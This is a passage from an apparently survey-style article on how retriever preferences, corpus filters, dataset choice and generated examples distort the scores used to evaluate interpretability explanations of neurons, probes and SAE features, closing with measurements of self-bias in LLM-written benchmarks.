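The numbers are relative differences at the top rank, and negative ones mean a preference for model-written text. The unsupervised retrievers show no uniform preference. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight combinations of retriever and dataset in the study favored model-written text. In a few cases, such as E5 on SciFact, the training weakened an existing extreme preference. Some of the retrained models ranked a relevant document first for fewer than one query in ten, so their exact percentages are based on few cases.

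Training data can shift the preference in either direction. Contriever reached +96.4 after training on the human-written version of NQ320K and −49.7 after training on Llama 2's version. Xion and Nejdl also tested the perplexity account on individual pairs, measuring perplexity with the retriever's own network. If the account were right, the more predictable version would usually get the higher relevance score. It did in about half of the pairs, and in only 42% for unsupervised Contriever on SciFact.

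Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favored model-written text on every dataset, while the unsupervised and general-purpose ones gave mixed results. Their explanation is that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable than the rest of the collection and to use slightly rarer words, and model-written text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever trained to separate relevant passages from the others can learn these differences as a shortcut and then favor model-written text.

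To test whether relevance labels contribute to source bias, Huang and colleagues trained retrievers with different negative examples. When the negatives were passages marked as relevant to some other query, they had much the same style as the positives, and the preference for model-written text almost disappeared. On a scale from −1 (only model-written text in the top five results) to 1 (only human text), the average was −0.02, compared with −0.11 when a search had picked the negatives from the whole collection. The less biased retrievers were also less accurate. Changing the negatives changes their difficulty as well as their style, and Huang and colleagues conclude only that relevance labels are a plausible contributor to source bias, not the sole cause.

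According to this account, perplexity by itself explains little. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and relevance scores of only −0.02 to −0.03. The strong correlations that Wang and colleagues found are compatible with this result because they were between averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual documents.

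For the five retrievers trained on relevance labels, the average preference on five of the datasets was between −0.09 and −0.15, which means that model-written text took up 1.2 to 1.35 times as much of the top five as human text. In the tax-law example, a retriever that favored formal texts to the same degree would raise the formal share from 60% to between 64% and 67%, and the false label's score from 0.66 to 0.68 or 0.69. A bias of this size would matter in a close comparison, but the false label would still get most of its score because tax texts tend to be formal.

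The size and even the direction of a preference for formality can vary by model and topic. *ABNIRML* (2020) tested ranking models on formal and informal versions of answers from Yahoo Answers. Two of the models tended to rank formal text higher in the entertainment section and had no preference in the family section. A third, based on BERT, had no significant preference in entertainment and tended to rank informal text higher in family.

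### Preferences for familiar and prominent texts

Other preferences may affect interpretability tests more than source bias does, because they influence which instances of a concept a search returns. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, asked whether retrievers learn that some documents are relevant whatever the query. In a first experiment, they put the string "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others. Retrievers trained on this data had trouble finding the half of the relevant test documents that lacked the string.

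Retrievers in ordinary use show a similar effect. Valentini and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize, from embeddings alone, the kind of document that annotators mark as relevant. Low-scoring documents were harder to find, even for queries they answered. The difference persisted among Wikipedia paragraphs that were otherwise similar, and it was much smaller for BM25. Self-contained summaries of mainstream topics scored high, while niche, fragmentary or highly technical texts scored low. A search for tax law may therefore return many overview articles and few court filings or forum posts.

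Using a second retriever is only a partial check. Valentini and colleagues computed scores from three retrievers, and the scores had correlations of 0.49 to 0.69, probably because the retrievers had learned from overlapping data.

Retrievers also score text higher when it contains an answer their underlying language model already favors. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrievers pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. One sentence had the standard answer and the other had an alternative of the same type. They measured how strongly each retriever's underlying language model favored the standard answer without any search, and compared this with the difference in retrieval scores. The correlation was positive for all eight retrievers, ranging from 0.21 to 0.52. The bias also appeared when every answer in the comparison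 was correct.

Search systems can create a problem similar to the one that arises when an explainer and a scorer share knowledge. Suppose a feature fires on the names of a few famous capitals, and the explainer labels it "capital cities". A search for sentences about capital cities may mostly return Paris, London and Tokyo, in which case the label will pass the test. Sentences about Vaduz or Ngerulmud would refute the label because the feature doesn't fire on them, but the retriever is less likely to return them.

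Retrievers also tend to rank a document higher if it uses the exact words of the query, which *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) calls literal bias. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) measured this with pairs of documents that differed in one controlled respect, and found similar preferences for short documents, repeated names and information near the beginning. When several of these biases favored a document that lacked the answer, retrievers chose the document that contained it in less than 10% of cases. If a feature fires on the word "tax" in any context, literal bias makes "tax law" look like a better label than it is, because the search will return few texts about tax law that never use the word "tax".

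### Image search and AI search engines

Xion and Nejdl cite separate studies in which text-to-image retrieval favored AI-generated images and video retrieval favored AI-generated videos. A researcher who searches for pictures of a concept to test an image model could therefore collect too many synthetic ones, and might then mistake a unit that responds to the typical look of synthetic images for one that detects the concept.

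In AI search engines, a language model also decides which pages to cite. Dai, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, using news articles from 2024 labeled by political leaning, and found that the systems consistently tended to cite left-leaning sources. If a researcher used such a system to collect articles on immigration, political leaning could play the same role as formality in the tax-law example.

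Not every kind of system prefers model-written text. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, researchers told three language models whether a person or an AI had written each source document. This changed the quality of the models' citations by 3% to 18%, and the models could favor documents labeled as human-written. The retrievers in the source-bias experiments had only the text, with no author label.

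### From retriever bias to interpretability scores

None of these studies measured how a retriever's bias affects an interpretability score. The experiments on retrievers measured s(x) directly and found that it depends on more than relevance. Tětková and colleagues measured a later step, the effect of the examples' source on the direction of a linear probe, but did not isolate the effect of search. The claim that a retriever's preferences can raise the score of a false explanation is an inference from these results and the arithmetic of selection. It requires a unit that responds to the same property the retriever favors, and how often this happens is unknown.

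The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Contriever exists in two versions, before and after training on MS MARCO, with opposite source preferences. Researchers could use both to gather examples from one mixed collection, with the same explanations as queries and the same k, and then compare the scores. They would also need to check that both versions found equally relevant texts, because the training improves search as well as changing its preferences. Huang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison that leaves the retriever's weights alone. They take the average difference n between the embeddings of model-written and human-written versions, scaled to length 1, and remove it from each document's embedding v:

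v′ = v − ⟨v, n⟩n

In tests on five datasets, this step cut ANCE's average source preference by 90% and that of four other retrievers by 33% to 52%. If an explanation's score changed noticeably after this step, source bias would be a likely reason.

### When search makes a test better

Search may be the only practical way to find examples of rare concepts. On the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, 15% of the features in an average layer of a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired, and about another 15% fired at most 200 times. This was partly due to the choice of text, since only 1% of features never fired on a collection closer to the SAE's training data. But 10 million tokens make only about 310,000 passages of 32 tokens, so a concept that occurs in one passage in a million will probably not appear among them. A billion passages would contain about a thousand examples for a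 search to find.

If researchers knew s(x) for each text, they could weight it by 1/s(x) and recover the original mixture. This is impossible with a fixed cutoff, because every text below it has s(x) = 0. They can reduce the bias by drawing 100 texts at random from the first 10,000 results instead of taking the first 100, which gives each of those 10,000 the same chance of being chosen. This should also dilute the retriever's preferences, in line with the narrowing gap that Dai, Zhou and colleagues found further down the list. However, someone then has to remove more off-topic texts.

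Search also makes it easy to look for counterexamples. In the tax-law case, a researcher who suspects that the feature responds to formal style rather than tax law can search for informal forum posts about tax and formal letters about other subjects. With 100 of each, the feature fires on 10 of the posts and 90 of the letters. The label "tax law" predicts the reverse, so its balanced accuracy falls from 0.74 to 0.10. If the feature did respond to tax law, the label would still score 0.90.

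## Web datasets and the filters that shape them

Drawing test passages at random removes a retriever's preferences, but a random sample only represents the collection it came from. If a type of text makes up a share p of the collection, the chance that n random passages include none of it is

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one passage in 10,000 contains a certain kind of text, a sample of 10,000 passages has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 100,000 will almost certainly include it. But if the dataset contains no such text, as with the formal reports that never contained "won't", a larger sample doesn't help.

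Web datasets often exclude some kinds of text on purpose. The makers of C4, a widely used set of cleaned web pages from Google, removed every page containing a curly bracket because they treated the bracket as a sign of stray program code. Suppose a feature fires on opening brackets of every kind, and an explainer given only text from C4 describes it as "round and square opening brackets". Every random sample of C4 will support this description, but a JavaScript file would refute it because the feature would also fire on the file's curly brackets.

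### Labels that change with the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early warning that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset used to study it. The paper looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters taking documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets.

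The team then read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the ones that most strongly activated a neuron or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random ones. However, the patterns changed with the dataset, and the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in BERT's activation space gave patterns about as often as neurons did, at 82%.

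Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, which occupy mostly separate regions of the activation space. A linear classifier could identify the source dataset of most sentences. Each dataset's highest-scoring sentences in any direction therefore come from a different region, and because BERT places similar sentences close together, they tend to share a pattern even if the direction has no general meaning. Trends in word frequency also varied between datasets. For about a quarter of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose within one dataset. The trend was steady and in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for only 6% of pairs.

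Image models have the same problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used NetDissect to label the neurons of a scene classifier. NetDissect compares the areas of an image where a neuron fires with areas that people have marked as, say, "horse", and gives the neuron the label with the greatest overlap. They ran it once with ADE20k, a set of 19,733 labeled images, and once with 10,103 images from Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that received a label from both, 69 got very different ones according to the full list in the appendix (the main text gives 60). Neuron 239, for example, was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

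Only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their labels, so the labels probably differ mainly because the image sets differ, rather than because single neurons respond to two things, such as pool tables and horses. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed instead of the whole room. NetDissect also has to choose among the labels a dataset offers, so the best match may still be poor.

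Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the target model's training data, and offer a way to measure the resemblance. They retrained the classifier's last layer to reproduce its original predictions, using only images from either ADE20k or Pascal. The retrained version matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. Neither dataset therefore covers everything the classifier does, even when the retrained layer can use all of the classifier's visual features and not just the labeled concepts.

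### Accurate linear probes that miss their concept

Linear probes for the same concept can detect different things when they are trained on different datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained probes for 32 concepts on two image datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The probes separated images with and without the concept well, with average AUCs of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. However, the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, and unrelated directions would have a similarity of about zero.

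Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a linear probe can detect a concept that is absent from its training images. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on other images without horses and kept 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. These became the "horse" examples for training a second linear probe. Averaged over 148 concepts, the second probes correctly classified 74% of held-out images, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

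The second linear probe must have relied on things that tend to accompany horses, such as fields or fences. The first, ordinary probe probably does too, since the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Part of that similarity follows from the method, because the first probe picked the examples for the second. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence. Accuracy on random held-out images can't show whether a probe detects horses or their surroundings, because those images come from the same collection as the training images and show horses in the same kinds of places. Testing the probe on images of horses indoors and of empty fields could distinguish the two.

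The examples without the concept also matter. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that choosing different negative examples could substantially change what a concept's direction meant in a skin cancer model. They also showed with synthetic images that a direction trained on stripes in one part of the picture can come to represent stripes in that position rather than stripes in general.

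### Four scores under changing conditions

The most detailed measurements for SAE features come from van der Ben and colleagues, who tested about 250 features in each of two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger, multilingual Apertus-8B. They varied four parts of the scoring process one at a time:

- the corpus, which was the Pile (a mixed collection that both SAEs were trained on), C4, Wikipedia or program code from GitHub
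- the draw, meaning which ten of a feature's 100 strongest passages in the Pile they used, repeated five times
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The team used purity as well as simulation, detection and fuzzing. To measure purity, a model rates whether each passage expresses the concept in the explanation. A feature has high purity if it activates most strongly on passages that express the concept.

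Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The first variance measures how much scores differ between features, and the second measures how much one feature's score changes when the conditions change. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 between features and 0.1 within a feature, the ICC is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor. An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero, although a true share of variance can't.

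| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The first number in each pair is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Changing an explanation's wording hardly affected its simulation and detection scores, so these scores depend on its meaning. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, but paraphrases from GPT-4o-mini gave similar results for both scores. Changing the passages, by using a different corpus or a new draw, left almost nothing of a feature's earlier score.

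For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 each time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Since the explanation barely changed, van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise came from the test passages.

The averages suggest that some of this noise affected all features at once. Over about 240 Pythia features, the mean simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. For Apertus they were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Random variation in individual features would mostly average out, and it would not produce the same pattern in two different models. Something shared by all features within a draw, perhaps a random seed, probably shifted their scores together. The ICC counts this shift as variation within features, which helps explain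 the negative values. A rough calculation from the published means, standard deviations and ICC suggests that Pythia's ICC would be about 0.12 without the shift, which is still poor.

Detection has a different weakness, the small size of its test. With ten activating and ten non-activating passages, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. In the draw experiment, the standard deviation between features was also about 0.05, so two features typically differed by about one answer. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per feature, which should make detection more reliable, but nobody has repeated the whole comparison at that size.

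Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs. The design accounts for 3% or less of the variance they attribute to the five factors, except for detection on Apertus, where they report 15% in their table and 11% in their text. They consider these shares approximate, but the comparison still suggests that when a paper reports a small advantage for a new SAE based on one corpus and one draw, the advantage may come from the passages rather than the SAE.

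### Specialization or noise

A low ICC for draws is always a defect, because the choice of ten passages is unrelated to the feature, but a low ICC for corpora is harder to interpret. A feature may be easy to explain in encyclopedia articles, where it follows one clear pattern, and hard to explain in program code, where it fires on something else or rarely fires at all. Its scores should then differ between the two corpora, and a method that gave it the same score in both would miss a real difference.

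Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but argue that specialization can't be the whole explanation, since scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which they describe as general web text. The ten best features on the two corpora, ranked by simulation, reportedly overlapped only 0.68 times as much as expected by chance. This ratio is weak evidence, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 2.63. Two random top tens drawn from 190 features share about half a feature on average. A single pair of lists would therefore give a ratio of 0 if they shared no features and about 2 if they shared one, so 0.68 has to be an average over several pairs of corpora.

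The Pile and C4 also differ more than their shared description suggests. The Pile includes scientific papers, legal documents and mathematics problems. C4's cleaning rules delete every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, which removes most headings. This may have affected two of the published examples, because an explainer can't identify a heading detector from a corpus with hardly any headings. For one Apertus feature, the explanation from the Pile was about headings, titles and introductory sections, while the one from C4 was about descriptions of physical properties. For another, the explanation from the Pile was again about titles and headings, while the one from C4 was about the ends of phrases.

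The draw experiment is better evidence of noise because all its passages came from the Pile. For detection on Apertus, the ICC was 0.41 across four corpora and only 0.07 across five draws from the Pile. The two experiments selected passages differently, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. But redrawing passages changes the scores so much that we can't attribute the differences between corpora to specialization.

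Stable scores across corpora can be misleading too. The first Apertus feature above also had an explanation from Wikipedia, about the attribution of statements and beliefs, and one from GitHub, about assembly language. The four simulation scores were 0.68, 0.77, 0.82 and 0.82, and van der Ben and colleagues present the feature as an example of stability. But each explanation was tested only on the corpus it came from. The four explanations have almost nothing in common, so at most one of them can be a complete account of the feature, yet all four scored well. The explanations of a Pythia feature are easier to reconcile. They were "specific bacterial species" on the Pile, with a score of 0.87, and computer viruses on GitHub, with 0.79. The feature probably responds to viruses and infections of both kinds, and each explanation was tested only on the kind its corpus contained.

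This is circular validation through a shared corpus. Researchers could expose it by testing all four explanations of a feature on all four corpora, which gives 16 scores instead of 4. If "bacterial species" scored 0.87 on the Pile but near zero on GitHub, where the feature still fired, the label would be too narrow. If the feature did not fire on GitHub, it would be specialized, and the label might be right. If the scores varied widely even between samples of one corpus, the test would be too noisy to decide.

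### Features that a corpus never activates

A feature that never fires on a corpus gets no explanation or score for that corpus, so it drops out of the average. Van der Ben and colleagues used samples of 10,000 short passages from each corpus. Of their Pythia features, 258 fired at least once on the Pile, 236 on C4, 223 on GitHub and 215 on Wikipedia, but only 190 fired on all four. Requiring ten activating passages per feature on every corpus would have left 121.

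Paulo and colleagues found a similar gap using far more text. In their large SAE, 15% of features never fired on RedPajama-v2, a large web corpus, but only 1% never fired on the Pile. At least 14% of the features, or more than 18,000 in an average layer, therefore fired on the Pile but not on RedPajama-v2. A smaller SAE with 16,000 features had fewer rarely active features on RedPajama-v2. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had learned more features specific to its training data.

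The choice of corpus accounted for only some of the silent features. The team had cut the text into 256-token passages, while the SAE was trained on 1,024-token passages. With the longer passages, the share of silent features fell from 15% to 5%. Some features apparently need a long run of text before they fire, whatever its subject.

The features that fired were about equally easy to explain on both corpora, with a median detection score of 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on the Pile. This is reassuring for comparisons of averages, but each median leaves out the features that didn't fire on that corpus. An auditor looking for a rare and dangerous behavior may care most about those features.

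### Where web text comes from

Most large text corpora start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with a new snapshot every month or two. C4 is a cleaned version of one snapshot from 2019. RedPajama-v2 combines dozens of snapshots, and the Pile mixes Common Crawl pages with papers, books, code and Wikipedia. Each corpus has its own filters, which shape the collection as a retriever's preferences shape its results. The counterpart of s(x) is f(x), the chance that a page of type x passes the filters.

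C4's filters are fixed rules, so anyone can work out that f is zero for a page with a curly bracket. Filters based on models are harder to inspect. A common method is to train a classifier on pages the makers consider good, such as encyclopedia articles, and keep the web pages that most resemble them. For FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, Llama 3 rated a sample of pages and a small classifier learned to predict the ratings. If researchers test features on FineWeb-Edu with an explainer from the Llama family, like the one Paulo and colleagues used, a related model has already influenced which passages are in the corpus.

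Datasets of captioned images are often filtered with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image. LAION-5B, a set of more than five billion captioned images, excludes pairs that CLIP scored as a poor match. This filter removes many useless captions, but also good ones that CLIP scored too low. For someone testing a unit inside CLIP, the missing images may be the most informative, because they show where CLIP's representation of a concept differs from a person's.

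The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audits the origins and licenses of AI datasets. These audits show which sources went into a corpus, but to estimate f(x), researchers would also need a sample of what the filters removed.

AI text also makes up a growing share of the raw web data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the latest snapshot, about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained text that AI had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

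AI detectors make mistakes, so the team combined two and corrected for their error rates, partly by using snapshots from before 2022, when there was little AI text. The correction is imperfect, since it still gives 0.8% to 4.9% for 2019, depending on how well connected the websites are. Errors of that size can't account for the rise. The 24% is the share of pages with any AI text, so AI could have written a smaller share of all words.

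A random sample from a new crawl will therefore contain many more model-written pages than one from C4 or the Pile, which date from before the rise. The share of these pages also varies by website. In August 2026 it was 27.5% on the least connected websites, which include many small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6% on the most connected ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Suppose a feature fires on every page with AI text and no others, but its label is "small businesses and personal sites". In a test with equal numbers of pages from the two groups, the label would predict the feature with a balanced accuracy of 0.63, even though it is wrong about the cause.

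Filters can raise or lower this share. If a quality classifier kept pages with AI text twice as often as other pages, their share would rise from 24% of the crawl to 39% of the corpus. If it kept them half as often, their share would fall to 14%. Retrievers often rank model-written text higher, but how a quality classifier scores such text depends on its training and has to be measured separately.

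### Different names, shared sources

An explanation that holds up on two datasets seems better supported than one tested on a single dataset. How much better depends on what the datasets have in common, which their names may not show. Two of the four datasets in the BERT study consist of Wikipedia text. Van der Ben and colleagues used Wikipedia and GitHub code as corpora less similar to the training data, but the Pile contains text from both. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used images from Broden, a collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, so their images partly overlap with those used by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

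The similar scores that Paulo and colleagues found on RedPajama-v2 and the Pile are a milder case. Both corpora draw on Common Crawl, so neither can be used to test explanations on text that Common Crawl doesn't reach, such as private messages or pages behind a login. Agreement between them is stronger evidence against an accident of one sample than against a mistake caused by the limits of web text. Disagreement would be more informative, because the shared source should make the scores similar.

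A shared filter can have the same effect even if no document appears in both corpora. Suppose false explanations are tested on two corpora, and 30% pass each test. If the corpora's gaps were unrelated, 9% would pass both. Now suppose both corpora went through the same filter, which removed the counterexamples to 20% of the false explanations. Those explanations pass both tests. Of the remaining 80%, one in eight passes each test, and if those passes are independent, about 1.25% of all false explanations pass both by chance. In total, about 21% pass both tests, more than twice the 9% expected from unrelated gaps.

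Visokay and colleagues faced this problem with the five detectors they evaluated, which included an open and a commercial version of Pangram. The two versions' errors were so closely linked that the team did not treat the commercial one as a second opinion and used it only to check error rates. They could see this link because they had run both versions on texts of known origin. Interpretability researchers could do something similar with corpora by planting false explanations and counting how often two corpora fail to expose the same ones. For the bracket feature, C4 and any other corpus cleaned by its rules would lack curly brackets, while a collection of source code would include them.

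## Examples written or drawn by models

Generated examples can test an explanation on cases that a corpus lacks. For example, C4 contains no curly brackets, but a language model can write a line of JavaScript that contains them. Generated examples also make the test depend on the generator. If a generator is given the explanation "golden retriever", the test only shows how the unit responds to the golden retrievers that this generator produces.

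### Turning an explanation into pictures

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, applies this idea to image models. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, designed it for explanations in free wording, for which nobody may have collected labeled photographs. It works in three steps:

1. A text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), draws a set of pictures from the explanation, for instance 50.
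2. The target model processes these pictures and a control set of natural photographs, usually validation images from the dataset it was trained on. Researchers record the unit's activation on each picture, averaging over the picture if the unit has a separate value for each position.
3. Two scores compare the activations a₁ … aₙ on the control photographs with the activations b₁ … bₘ on the generated pictures.

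AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n × m)

MAD = (b̄ − ā) / s_a

MAD stands for mean activation difference, and s_a is the standard deviation of the control activations. Suppose four control photographs have activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two generated pictures have 2.5 and 4. The generated picture has the higher activation in 7 of the 8 pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The generated pictures average 3.25 and the controls average 1.5. Dividing the difference by s_a, which is 1.29, gives a MAD of 1.36. AUC can't exceed 1, while MAD keeps rising as the generated pictures activate the unit more strongly.

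Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on the output neurons of four image classifiers, where each neuron's class is known. Correct explanations had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen ones 0.44 to 0.49. On hidden neurons, whose meaning nobody knows, the labeling methods CLIP-Dissect and INVERT averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, and a third method, MILAN, between 0.44 and 0.65. INVERT may have an advantage because it also chooses its labels by AUC.

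A true explanation can get a low CoSy score if the image generator, SDXL, draws the wrong thing. MILAN tends to produce labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator has trouble drawing. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good explanation should be understandable to people anyway. But a neuron in an early layer may really respond to white areas, and the label would then be correct even if SDXL couldn't draw it.

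### The generator's version of a concept

CoSy's pictures are meant to be prototypical, so they are poor at exposing explanations that are too broad. Suppose a neuron fires on songbirds but not on penguins or ostriches, and its label is "birds". If a generator draws 49 songbirds and one penguin, the neuron fires on 98% of the pictures. In a collection of bird photographs where 30% are not songbirds, it would fire on only 70%. The false label looks accurate because the generator draws too few of the birds that contradict it, just as the missing "won't" hid the error in generation scoring.

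In Kopf and colleagues' tests, generated pictures activated output neurons slightly more than natural photographs of the same class. The gap was small compared with its variation between classes. The generated pictures may have been more typical of their class, but other differences between the two sets could also explain the gap.

Image generators also add a style to the subject. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) compared three generators on the same concepts. An older version of Stable Diffusion tended to produce realistic photographs, while SDXL and FLUX produced more stylized pictures, with FLUX the most cinematic. The prompt also affects style. CoSy's prompts specify close-ups when the target model recognizes objects, so a neuron that responds to close-ups would respond to the generated pictures of almost any object.

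### Separating the concept from the generated look

CoSy's two sets of images differ in origin as well as subject, because only the control images are natural. A neuron that responded to the general look of generated images would therefore get an AUC near 1 for "golden retriever", "teapot" or any other label.

The random explanations in Kopf and colleagues' check help test whether neurons respond to generated images as such. Pictures generated from these explanations activated the output neurons no more than natural photographs did, so those neurons evidently don't. The check covered only output neurons, which training pushes to recognize a single class, whereas people need CoSy for hidden ones. MILAN's low scores offer some indirect reassurance, since a general response to generated pictures would have raised those scores too. Researchers can run the same check on any hidden neuron by generating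 pictures for unrelated labels.

Another solution is to generate both sides of the comparison. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) ask a language model for sibling concepts, such as other dog breeds if the label is "golden retriever". The language model then writes captions for the label and its siblings, and an image generator makes pictures from the captions. The score has the same formula as CoSy's AUC, but uses the sibling pictures in place of natural photographs.

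Siblings also serve as hard negatives. The table gives idealized AUCs for the label "golden retriever" and four possible neurons. These values apply if the generator puts a lawn behind retrievers but behind nothing else, and if real retrievers stand on lawns as often as other dogs do. "Other things" means pictures without dogs or lawns.

| What the neuron responds to | Generated retrievers vs. natural photos of other things | Generated retrievers vs. generated pictures of other things | Generated retrievers vs. generated pictures of other breeds | Real retrievers vs. real photos of other breeds |
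|---|---|---|---|---|
| golden retrievers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| lawns | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| dogs of any breed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the look of generated images | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Generated control pictures expose a neuron that responds to the look of generated pictures, and pictures of other dog breeds expose one that responds to all dogs. A neuron that responds to lawns passes every test with generated pictures, because the generator associates lawns with retrievers. Only natural photographs of retrievers reveal the mistake. These may be scarce, which is why researchers use generators, but even a few dozen would show whether a neuron fails to respond to most real retrievers.

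Editing real photographs keeps more of the scene constant than generating new images. Zaigrajew and colleagues asked an image editor to remove the labeled object and leave the rest unchanged. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation to almost zero. In other cases, the editor left the object in place or changed something else. Some edited pictures also had a different resolution, which may have lowered activations by itself. Removing an unrelated object from the same photographs would show how much editing alone lowers activations.

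### A labeler and a test with the same generator

LINE, a system by Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses generated pictures to find labels for neurons. It starts with ten candidate labels from ImageNet. In each round, Llama 3.1 8B proposes a new label, SDXL draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds and a final summary step, LINE keeps the label with the highest score. For one neuron, "pool table" had the highest score at the start, 0.88, but "weightlifting" scored 1.46 in the third round.

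CoSy also uses SDXL, so LINE chooses its labels with the same image generator that CoSy later uses to test them. To see whether this mattered, the team replaced SDXL with FLUX in LINE and left CoSy unchanged. They also ran a test without generated images. It measured the correlation between a neuron's activation on natural photographs and how well each photograph matches the label, as scored by SigLIP, a model that compares images with text.

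| Version of LINE | CoSy AUC | CoSy MAD | Correlation on natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| FLUX | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| SDXL, starting labels only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |

The matching generator raised CoSy's scores slightly but made almost no difference on natural photographs. LINE's lead over other labeling methods didn't depend on it, since LINE with FLUX still beat the best of them, which had an average AUC of 0.84.

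The bottom row of the table, which shows LINE's scores without the search for new labels, is more worrying. The search raised the MAD by 23% but the natural-photograph correlation by only 0.002. Much of the apparent improvement may be specific to generated pictures. The natural-photograph test may also be too weak to detect better labels, because all of its correlations are close to zero.

### Self-bias in generated benchmarks

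Language models now write benchmarks for other language models, and here researchers have measured the effect of a shared source directly. Self-bias is the advantage a model has on a benchmark that it generated. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied it in translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language pair, all three translated them, and the model that had written the texts graded the translations. The team converted the grades into ranks, with 1 as the best, and calculated

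self-bias = model's rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other models' benchmarks

A negative number means a model does better on its own benchmark. For translations into English from four languages with little training data (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish), each model came first on its own benchmark, with an average rank between 1.12 and 1.22. On the other models' benchmarks, the average ranks were between 1.46 and 1.78.

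To isolate the effect of the test set, Xu and colleagues let each model write the texts but graded the results with a separate translation metric.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| wrote the texts and graded the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

They also isolated the effect of grading by using texts that people had written. In this setup, self-bias was between −0.30 and −0.44. The effects of writing and grading aren't additive, since GPT's bias was larger as a grader alone than in both roles. But for all three models, doing both jobs produced significantly more self-bias than only writing the texts.

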